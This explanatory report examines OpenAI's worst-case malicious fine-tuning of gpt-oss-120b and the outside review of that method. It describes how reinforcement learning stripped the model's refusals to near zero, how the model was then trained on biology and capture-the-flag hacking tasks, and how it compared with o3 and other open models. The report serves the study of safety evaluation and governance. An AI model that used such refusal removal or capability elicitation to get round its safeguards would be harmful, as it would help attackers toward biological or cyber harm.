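# The outside expert review of OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests for gpt-oss

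## The gpt-oss release and the terms of the outside review

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model further to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker might get out of it. They also asked outside reviewers to criticise the method, namely the non-profit organisations METR and SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the models, reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations, that the company acted on 11 of them, and that the changes strengthened its testing. METR, which made 17 of the 22, published its own account in October 2025. It credits OpenAI with at least partly addressing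 each of its six most urgent requests, but objects that the company has not published clear criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. OpenAI and METR mostly agree on what happened, but they dispute how much the count of 11 shows about the reviewers' influence on the tests and on the decision to release.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments and calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning, or MFT. All the authors work at OpenAI, so the company is reporting on its own tests. They found that the retrained model scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its danger level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was also below that level.

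### Open weights, and why refusals are a poor guide

Companies usually keep the weights of their best models (the numbers set during training that determine a model's output) on their own servers, and customers use the models remotely. This lets the company monitor use, close abusive accounts and correct faults it discovers after launch. It loses these controls once the weights are public, because users can run the model without it. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI concedes that after release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. The company also had little recent practice with open releases. Fortune (2025) reported on launch day that it had released no open model since GPT-2.

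Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and when Google and Meta released earlier open-weight models, they reported how often those models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues accept that these refusal rates carry some information, but point out that they describe only the model as released, which an attacker can change. To test how easily refusals could be removed, they gave gpt-oss an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. After what they call mild tuning of the settings, refusals fell to nearly 0% and the model's general ability held up. Other people had already made and shared "uncensored" versions of earlier open models.

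A model's refusals can greatly lower its test scores. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss model scores about zero on them because it always refuses. After retraining, it scores higher than human specialists, whose score OpenAI puts at roughly 20%. The near-zero score therefore doesn't measure what the model knows. For an open release, the useful measure is what the model can do, including things it would normally refuse. Drawing this out through further training, tools, prompting or repeated attempts is called elicitation, and much of the reviewers' feedback concerned it.

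Wallace and colleagues describe a second kind of attack, in which someone goes beyond removing refusals and trains the model in the dangerous subject itself. Skills in biology and hacking have legitimate uses, so a team that improves the model for ordinary science may also raise its dangerous abilities unintentionally. OpenAI had made a similar argument before it had an open model to release, in a comment to a US government agency that it quotes in the model card. It said that a rigorous assessment should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the weights.

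The safety of such a release can be judged by absolute risk, the danger the model poses by itself, or by marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of models people can already download. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that nobody can intervene much after an open release. They also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, since a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level. OpenAI therefore asked both whether an attacker could push gpt-oss past the company's danger threshold and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

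### The Preparedness Framework as it stood in August 2025

The danger threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding which safeguards they require. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was in force when gpt-oss was released. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

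The framework's three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to deploy one until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability poses a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and requires safeguards even during development. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

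OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that existing frontier models were "solidly below" the High threshold in cybersecurity and self-improvement. Most of the argument about gpt-oss is therefore about biology.

A High finding would have been very awkward for a model with public weights. OpenAI lists three arguments a company can make about malicious users: they cannot get the model to comply, monitoring will catch them, or only trusted people have access. Retraining defeats the first, at least where it relies on refusals, and the other two require the model to run on a monitored server. One remaining option is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI did filter the pre-training data for it, but the filtered model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model whose biology data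 had not been cut back in the same way. The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a High system without comparable safeguards, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not need that clause because it found that gpt-oss was not High.

To judge whether a model has reached High, OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test it sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached High. On TroubleshootingBench, which tests the ability to diagnose mistakes in laboratory procedures, the threshold was 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of those OpenAI tested. Testers are supposed to approximate what the assumed attacker could extract from the model,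 and the framework names fine-tuning as the appropriate step if the weights will be public. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

The formal determination depends on the scores but also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The framework has no rule that crossing a given number of thresholds makes a model High. This leaves room for good sense, since each test is a rough proxy. But it also means that an outsider who knows all the scores cannot work out what the determination should be.

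Responsibility runs through several hands:

- The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test report. It can determine that a model has crossed a threshold, determine that it has not, or ask for deeper research. It then makes recommendations about deployment.
- OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to release. It appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can decide without the SAG's participation.
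- A committee of OpenAI's board can review those decisions, and the board may reverse them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the policy, also says that the SAG gives guidance and leadership makes the final decision. The SAG's reported finding that gpt-oss-120b was below High was therefore about capability, and the decision to publish the weights belonged to leadership.

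Under the policy, the SAG "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on the evidence, which it then weighs with everything else it considers. The policy did not require OpenAI to commission a review of its fine-tuning method, and OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so. But the reviewers advised the researchers and the SAG, itself an advisory body, rather than the people who decided on the release.

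### The reviewers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might become. It also published an evaluation report on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR says its goal in the gpt-oss review was to help OpenAI determine whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model past the framework's thresholds. It calls this a methodology review, a term it takes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In such a review, outsiders critique how a developer tests for risk but do not test the model themselves.

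SecureBio evaluates and works to reduce the risks of new biotechnologies. It also writes tests that AI companies use, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Daniel Kang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, studies AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues cite three academic works to support the statement that models can find real software vulnerabilities, and Kang is an author of all three. They also cite his research when listing their study's weaknesses, because he and his co-authors had shown that several AI agents working in a hierarchy are better at hacking than the kind of simple set-up OpenAI used. OpenAI had therefore picked a cybersecurity reviewer whose published results gave reason to doubt that OpenAI's tests reached the model's limit.

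Besides reviewing the method, SecureBio tested the model that the method produced. OpenAI writes that SecureBio evaluated gpt-oss-120b with fixed question sets, longer biology design problems, tasks for AI agents and manual red-teaming, in which experts probe a model by hand for dangerous behaviour. SecureBio placed the fine-tuned version generally above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model that nobody had fine-tuned for the comparison, and below o3. Testing the model let SecureBio judge the fine-tuning by its product and not only by a written description, but it also meant that SecureBio was commenting on evidence that included its own tests and results. Its approval or criticism is a different sort of evidence from METR's, and the published total of 22 recommendations does not separate the two.

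The number of reviewers is also a little unclear. OpenAI names three in the model card, but Wallace and colleagues thank "numerous external people and groups" in their acknowledgements, and "especially" those three. Either way, METR made most of the recommendations, and everyone else made five in total.

### What the reviewers saw and what they could ask for

OpenAI says it gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, non-public details of the fine-tuning data and methods, information about the scaffolding (the tools and software around a model during a test), and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. It says the material included results from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, one of its closed models. METR's similar list adds that the draft contained preliminary results for o4-mini, that the data details covered composition and the specific training tasks, and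 that OpenAI also supplied transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests.

METR's list contains o4-mini results throughout and none from gpt-oss because, according to METR, OpenAI ran the fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b after the reviewers had commented, and in light of their recommendations. That order helped the reviewers influence the tests, since advice on an experiment is most useful before it is run. o4-mini was a reasonable stand-in. The two models are close on general benchmarks, with gpt-oss-120b scoring 80.1% and o4-mini 81.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions without tools, and Wallace and colleagues found them close on biology too.

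From the material it had, METR could not check the results on which the release depended. Transcripts matter a good deal for such a check. Wallace and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned gpt-oss's poor hacking performance to bad time management, trouble using tools, and a habit of abandoning promising approaches too early. An experienced outsider reading the transcripts might have agreed that the model was not good enough, or might have spotted failures that a better set-up would fix, which would mean that the measured score was too low. METR was able to review transcripts in this way for o4-mini. It later read the gpt-oss paper once it was public.

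The rules on what reviewers could recommend come from METR's account; OpenAI leaves them out of its own description of the review. METR wrote under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, so OpenAI at least saw this description and let it stand. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope if it:

- concerned better elicitation of dangerous capabilities, or additional evaluations and benchmarks;
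- was relevant to catastrophic risk; and
- could be carried out within 14 business days, with data that OpenAI could obtain.

METR calls this scope "intentionally narrow", which has practical advantages. OpenAI wanted advice it could use before launch, and a short list of feasible changes is easier to check afterwards than a list of aspirations. But 14 business days is far too short to recruit for and run a laboratory study. OpenAI's framework includes third-party laboratory studies among its deeper investigations, and they could show whether a model really helps a novice with lab work. Within this scope, a reviewer who thought benchmark scores were the wrong sort of evidence could recommend only more benchmarks.

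OpenAI had also changed its guidelines for reviewers. METR notes that an earlier version included mitigations (ways of making the model less dangerous) alongside elicitation and evaluations. METR gives no reason for the change. It suggested one mitigation anyway and marked it as low priority. Under the final rules, reviewers could recommend more rigorous testing but not changes to the model before release. The figure of 22 covers what reviewers asked for under these limits, and we can't know what they would have added without them.

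### What OpenAI did not ask

OpenAI writes in the model card that it engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method. The review METR describes was narrower than "validate" suggests. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing the weights. Self-improvement, the third Tracked Category, was not part of the fine-tuning experiments, so it was not part of the review either. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they thought the model was far from High in that category and unlikely to get much closer with a little extra training.

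OpenAI asked METR to assess whether the company had clearly stated its reasons for its thresholds and properly elicited the evidence, but not whether the thresholds were valid. A reviewer might believe, for example, that a model could give a novice real help while scoring below experts on every one of OpenAI's tests. That would be an objection to where OpenAI set its thresholds, which was outside the review's scope. METR did press for clear criteria, and its main remaining complaint was about the answer it received.

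The last exclusion concerns attackers with more resources than Wallace and colleagues assume. Their attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can do substantial extra training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. METR points out that it was not asked about better-resourced actors, and gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the new weights for others to build on. This could hardly happen with a closed model. With an open one, the person who misuses the result need not know the people who did the expensive work, so an attacker may obtain a model that cost more to retrain than their own budget allows.

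### Dates and delays

Neither OpenAI nor METR dates the review itself. The surrounding events are easier to place (all in 2025):

- 31 March: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would release its first open language model since GPT-2, as ASCII.jp (2025) reported.
- 15 April: OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.
- 16 May: Wallace and colleagues consulted the websites of hacking competitions whose challenges they used, according to the access dates in their references. Some of the work was under way by then.
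- 10 June: Altman put off the release to "later this summer but not June". The reason he gave, in the post that Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) reproduced, was that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing".
- 11 July (12 July in some time zones): Altman postponed the release again, a week before the new date, and set no other.
- 17 July: OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT Agent, the product it treated as High in biology.
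- 5 August: OpenAI released the models, the model card and the paper on malicious fine-tuning.
- October: METR published its account.

Only the second delay concerned safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that weights, once out, "can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, likewise said "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, treated the postponement as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese developers of open models.

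Altman did not mention outside reviewers when he announced the July delay, and METR and OpenAI do not mention a delay when they describe the review. The delay and the review could still be connected, because the release came 16 business days after his announcement, just enough time for changes with a limit of 14 business days.

The limited evidence on timing suggests that the review began before the delay. Wallace and colleagues write that SecureBio finished its analysis before the release of two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and Kimi K2 came out within days of Altman's July post. By then SecureBio was testing a fine-tuned gpt-oss, and METR places the fine-tuning after the recommendations. If OpenAI did the work in a single round, the reviewers had sent their advice before the delay. OpenAI may have used the extra weeks to act on that advice, to compare gpt-oss with the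 two new models, or to run tests unrelated to the review.

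## The fine-tuning experiments that were reviewed

OpenAI removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and gave it extra training in biology or in hacking. It then compared the retrained models' test scores with those of human experts, its closed model o3, and open models already available for download. Wallace and colleagues describe the training only in general terms because a fuller account could help attackers, and OpenAI did not release the retrained weights.

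### The assumed attacker and the training

The assumed attacker has a seven-figure computing budget but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The cost of the training run itself is probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost roughly $4 million to $6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. But a developer also has to pay for researchers, data, experiments and failed runs, so the attacker could not repeat OpenAI's work. The attacker could still afford a great deal of extra training.

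Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, so they used the reinforcement-learning software OpenAI trains its own reasoning models with. Outsiders would not have this software, which makes the test stricter. But OpenAI had to finish testing before its launch, and attackers can keep trying new methods for as long as copies of the weights exist.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer steers the result by choosing the tasks and what the grader rewards. OpenAI had already used this technique to remove refusals from other recent models, including ChatGPT Agent. Wallace and colleagues report separate scores for the model with only its refusals removed, so readers can distinguish what the model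 already knew from what the extra training taught it.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search and read the web while it reasoned, because the company's earlier work had found that browsing raises biology scores. The training tasks included public biology and chemistry question sets, private sets OpenAI had built, and browsing tasks used to train its Deep Research product. The most specialised was a new set of laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. In early experiments, the model had trailed human experts most at finding such errors, and METR had asked for training data closer to the ProtocolQA test. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have.

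For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or decodes something to recover a hidden string, the "flag". The model worked in an isolated computing environment with a terminal, standard security tools and web access. It trained on 264 challenges in cryptography, web applications, reverse engineering and other areas, at high-school or college level or with no assigned level. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public set to decide when to stop training. Because many solutions to old challenges are online, they had o3 list sites that carried them, then blocked those sites and any pages that contained the flag. They saw no case in which the model cheated through the browser.

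All of this training started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, but the scores in OpenAI's model card come from the release version. So the numbers in the two documents are not exactly comparable, and the documents conflict in a few places.

### Four biology tests and their human baselines

OpenAI tested skills that someone creating a biological threat would need, mostly with questions that are harmless in themselves. It also gave several of the tests to scientists as an expert baseline. None of the experiments put a novice in a laboratory, although High capability in biology depends on what a model enables a novice to do.

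The **long-form biorisk questions** are the most openly dangerous of the four. They cover the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The released gpt-oss scores zero on them because it refuses to answer. Another language model grades the written answers against a detailed rubric. OpenAI compared its grades with those of a biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric on that expert's advice. Wallace and colleagues call the 20% expert baseline approximate.

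**Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting** is a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that people rarely write down. To answer some questions, a person might have to track down a paper's author or know people in the field. Others are hard for anyone who has not tried the procedure. OpenAI has never published the questions, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Choosing the most common expert answer to each question gives a higher score, 80%, because different experts make different mistakes.

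**ProtocolQA** tests whether a model can find the error in a published laboratory protocol. FutureHouse, a research organisation, wrote it as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, which are harder because the model cannot choose from a list of options. Each question presents a protocol with a serious error, describes the bad result it would cause in the laboratory, and asks for a fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test, and their median score was 42%. OpenAI also gives a second baseline of 54%, which the model card attributes to the experts' consensus and Wallace and colleagues attribute to an expert at the 80th percentile. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison with experts, because all the models in the model card scored below 42%.

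A weakness of ProtocolQA is that the original protocols are public, so a model may have seen them in training or may find them with a browser. OpenAI therefore blocked protocol-sharing sites during the test. METR says that an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

OpenAI built **TroubleshootingBench** to try to avoid the problem of public protocols. It asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. Scientists who adapted a procedure from a publication had to change several steps. They then wrote three questions for each protocol. Each question introduces a mistake, often in a physical step such as homogenising tissue, and describes the failed outcome. OpenAI kept 52 of the more than 100 protocols. Twelve other PhD experts answered one question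 per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. The 36.4% threshold is the 80th-percentile score among those experts.

With only twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so recruiting one or two different people could have moved the threshold noticeably. Each of the 52 questions is worth almost two percentage points. The test is also so hard that even a strong specialist got only about a third of the questions right. A model could fall below the threshold and still be useful to a person with no training.

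The fully retrained model did as follows on the four tests, according to Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI:

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Above the 20% baseline | Lower | Within noise of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Above 63%, below 80% | One point higher in the paper; lower in the model card | About level with Kimi K2 |
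| ProtocolQA | Below 42% and 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below 36.4% | Lower | Above all three, by a statistically significant margin |

The model answered knowledge questions well but was poor at diagnosing what had gone wrong in a procedure, even though OpenAI had built a training set to improve that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to browsing, which implies that the specialised data contributed little.

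An unofficial online summary of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, apparently machine-made, reports ProtocolQA scores of 26.5% for the original model, 28.2% for the fully retrained one and 39.2% for o3. On TroubleshootingBench, it reports 25.7% for the retrained model and 32.2% for o3. The summary contradicts the paper about which model led on Tacit Knowledge, so these scores may also be wrong. If they are about right, OpenAI's retraining added less than two points on ProtocolQA and left the model at about half the 54% baseline.

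Such a small gain may mean that the model is already near its limit on this kind of problem, so an attacker would not get much further either. Or the training data may have been too small or too artificial to teach the skill, and a better-prepared attacker might succeed where OpenAI did not. The score alone cannot show which explanation is right, but it is more reassuring if several different methods fail.

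Wallace and colleagues also tried a method for biology that they call consensus@k. They had k copies of the model answer each question independently, then took the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve scores on either Tacit Knowledge or troubleshooting. This suggests that the model's errors were mostly not random slips, which a majority vote would tend to correct.

On biology, gpt-oss matched a version of o4-mini with its refusals removed, even though o4-mini had kept its biology data in pre-training (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text). Wallace and colleagues took the match as a sign that an attacker may not gain quickly by restoring the data that OpenAI had removed for gpt-oss. But they also list possible gains from restoring that data as a limitation of their study. The comparison is indirect because the two models differ in other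 ways, and nobody at OpenAI reports having pre-trained gpt-oss further on the removed data.

### SecureBio's tests of the retrained model

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio on four automated tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
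- The original Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) includes images, and human experts average 22% on it. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, all the models took a text-only version of 101 questions, so the 22% is not a direct comparison.
- World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions that only a small number of specialists could answer, often by inferring the result of an experiment from rare knowledge.

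Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss scored, on average, about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. They had no browsing version of R1, so they tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product that Perplexity had implied was R1 with web access. OpenAI acknowledges some uncertainty about the browsing set-up. It later compared the retrained gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking and found both competitive with it.

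OpenAI's two documents describe SecureBio's comparison with o3 differently. In the model card, OpenAI writes that SecureBio found the retrained model below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". SecureBio based that judgement on agent tasks and manual red-teaming as well as question sets. The model could easily match o3 on question sets and still be less dependable over a long task. Both descriptions come from OpenAI, but a reader can interpret the question-set averages more precisely. On average, gpt-oss scored closer to o3 on SecureBio's question sets than on OpenAI's own ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

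OpenAI reports that on an older 350-question virology test from SecureBio, o3 scored highest and every model, including gpt-oss, beat the average human score of 40%. Wallace and colleagues left this test out of their paper and instead used the VCT as an updated version of it.

### The hacking tests

The cybersecurity experiments produced much smaller changes. The original gpt-oss never refused on these tests, so removing refusals could not help. Training with a browser did not help much either. The model did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and what it found online helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues got both figures by using a language model to classify the attempts.

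OpenAI runs the model 16 times on each CTF challenge and reports pass@12, an estimate of the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. This suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and discard the failures. A majority vote was the more natural method for biology because a novice following a model's advice often cannot tell whether an attempt worked.

OpenAI reports that the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues say the training appeared to help slightly, but the scores stayed within the original model's confidence intervals, so the improvement could be noise.

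The harder test is what OpenAI calls a cyber range, an emulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an operation from start to finish. OpenAI rates four of its five ranges as easy and one as medium. In the medium one, the model has to exploit several weaknesses in an online shop and move between machines. Without help, every model scored 0%. The documents differ on what happened when testers supplied a rough plan of attack. Wallace and colleagues write that the 0% applied "unless they were given hints", but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

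The emulated networks are simpler than a real company's systems, and Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional could solve all five, though they never tested one. They argue that a good score would not prove High capability in cybersecurity, but that a poor one strongly suggests the model lacks skills it would need. A score of zero for every model is therefore evidence against High capability, but it doesn't show whether gpt-oss is better or worse than o3, or how much either would have to improve to begin succeeding.

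Most of the failures, such as the poor time management, came from weak general skills rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks, the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred CTF challenges changed little. An attacker might still reduce those weaknesses with better software around the model.

Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways of getting more from the model:

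- They trained it on successful solutions written by an internal predecessor of o3, including a version in which gpt-oss had reworded the solutions in its own style.
- They generated several possible next actions at each step and had the model choose the best, which they call internal best-of-k sampling.
- They looked at how the success rate grew as the model got more attempts at each challenge.

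None of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3, according to Wallace and colleagues. Four points is more than the three-point gap in the model card, but the two figures come from different versions of the model, so one cannot simply add them. They do show that the gap on this test is narrow. Because the error bars are several points wide, it is fair to say the two models performed about equally, and OpenAI calls their performance comparable.

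### How many attempts would an attacker need?

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this formula to the scores they had:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how closely the attempts resemble one another. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, p is 0.1 and each attempt has a 90% chance of failing. If the attempts are also independent, α is 1, and the chance that nine attempts all fail is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The model therefore has about a 61% chance of solving the challenge at least once in nine attempts.

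A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so repeated attempts help less than independent ones would. An α below 1 accounts for this. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and α is 0.5, nine attempts count as three (the square root of nine), and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

The number of attempts needed to reach a large target depends heavily on α. In this invented example, reaching 75% takes 14 attempts if α is 1, 174 if it is 0.5, and more than 600 if it is 0.4.

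Wallace and colleagues estimated 367 attempts for gpt-oss. They call the method naive, and the number is best read as "hundreds". If they fitted the curve to about 16 attempts per challenge, as in the model card, they were extrapolating a long way, and a small error in α would change the answer a lot. The formula also assumes that the success rate approaches 100% with more attempts. If the model has no chance on, say, a third of the challenges, it will never reach 75%.

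Needing hundreds of attempts would deter only some attackers. As Wallace and colleagues point out, a well-resourced group could use its own machines to search public source code for vulnerabilities, retrying as often as it liked. Someone trying to break into a live system could not fail hundreds of times without being noticed.

### The argument that gpt-oss is below High

OpenAI used the scores to support two conclusions. One is about absolute risk, and its reasoning is:

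1. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b is no more capable overall than o3.
2. o3 is below High capability.
3. Therefore gpt-oss-120b is below High capability, even in the hands of an attacker who fine-tunes it.

The comparison with o3 has decent support. The retrained model scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four main biology tests, at most one point above it on Tacit Knowledge, and about the same on SecureBio's question sets. It scored slightly lower on professional hacking challenges. Wallace and colleagues also made the biology comparison more demanding by using a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. This version stood in for what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. The emulated networks add nothing to the comparison with o3 because both models scored zero on them.

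A model that is weaker than o3 overall can still be stronger at the one thing an attacker needs. gpt-oss never led o3 by much on any of OpenAI's tests, which limits this possibility, but the tests cover only a sample of the relevant skills.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is with the model that OpenAI managed to make, and the conclusion is about the best that an attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have fallen short of the maximum, and give three reasons:

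- Their training sets were small and uneven. The hacking data, for example, covered cryptography well but contained no real, previously unknown software flaws.
- They gave the model basic tools, a browser or a terminal, and not the teams of agents with which Kang and others had got better results. Specialised software or a combination of different models might help too.
- They trained the model to reason better with what it already knew and did not add much new knowledge, whereas many harmful capabilities depend on combining facts about the world.

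OpenAI could have made a stronger case by having another team try to beat its scores. Without that, the main evidence that those scores were near the limit is that OpenAI's own alternatives (majority votes, extra attempts, and training on worked solutions) improved them little or not at all.

None of the gpt-oss experiments tests the claim that o3 was below High, which OpenAI had made earlier and outside critics have questioned. The expert baselines offer some evidence on this. METR notes that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA, and that it was also below the threshold on the new TroubleshootingBench. So the case that o3 was below High depends heavily on tests of finding errors in protocols. If those tests turned out to measure the wrong skill, or if a novice could do real harm without that skill, o3's status would be in doubt, and so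 would gpt-oss's.

OpenAI also has a more direct argument that does not depend on o3. The retrained model scored below experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench and could not complete any emulated network attack unaided. If a model needs those skills to reach High, gpt-oss falls short. The network results are substantial evidence for this argument, but the biology half still depends on how much protocol debugging matters to a novice. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless proxies that measure important steps rather than the whole process of causing harm.

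### The argument that the release adds little risk

OpenAI's other conclusion is about marginal risk:

1. Open models that people can already download are nearly as good at biology as the retrained gpt-oss.
2. An attacker who can already use those models gains little from gpt-oss.
3. Therefore releasing gpt-oss adds little biological risk.

This argument depends on the comparisons with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, not on o3 being below High. The comparisons mostly support it. On the long-form questions the differences were within noise, and Kimi K2 was about level on Tacit Knowledge. However, Wallace and colleagues describe the retrained gpt-oss as the strongest open model on average, and on TroubleshootingBench even the original, before any malicious training, did significantly better than the others. This exception is awkward for the argument because OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench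 to measure hands-on knowledge that is not available online. Wallace and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

The comparison also favoured gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune the rival models maliciously and tested all of them except the Perplexity product without browsing. With the same treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss adds little risk. But it also means that OpenAI underestimated how dangerous the existing open models could be, which makes a small increase over them less reassuring.

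It is harder to show that an attacker would gain little from a model with a similar score. Wallace and colleagues say they assessed marginal risk only by test scores, and that other differences between models might also matter, such as how easy they are to fine-tune and run and how often they invent facts. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics processor. If a rival with the same score needs far more hardware, gpt-oss would give some people abilities they could not otherwise use, and none of the tests would measure this.

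Wallace and colleagues compared the hacking scores only with o3's, so the cybersecurity results do not support the marginal argument. They chose this comparison because they believed that even the best released models were well below High in cybersecurity, which made the absolute argument enough. OpenAI's claim about not advancing open models therefore applies only to biology.

In the paper's August 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results taken together "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version that appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, they instead wrote that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The later wording is a conclusion about marginal risk and omits the release decision. Wallace and colleagues don't claim in either version to settle whether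 gpt-oss was High, which they leave to OpenAI's wider process.

OpenAI later relied on the same experiments when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it had fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content. It reasoned that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied because it had trained the new models without additional biological or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable, since an attacker who wanted dangerous abilities could start from the original gpt-oss anyway, but any gaps in the original experiments also apply to the new models.

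## OpenAI's published list of accepted and declined recommendations

OpenAI's model card describes its response to the review in a short summary next to the dangerous-capability tests and in an appendix that lists accepted and declined recommendations. OpenAI says the reviewers submitted 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them high urgency, and that it acted on 11 of the 22, including 9 of the urgent ones. OpenAI itself decided what counted as acting on a recommendation, and it wrote the card's only descriptions of what the reviewers had asked for.

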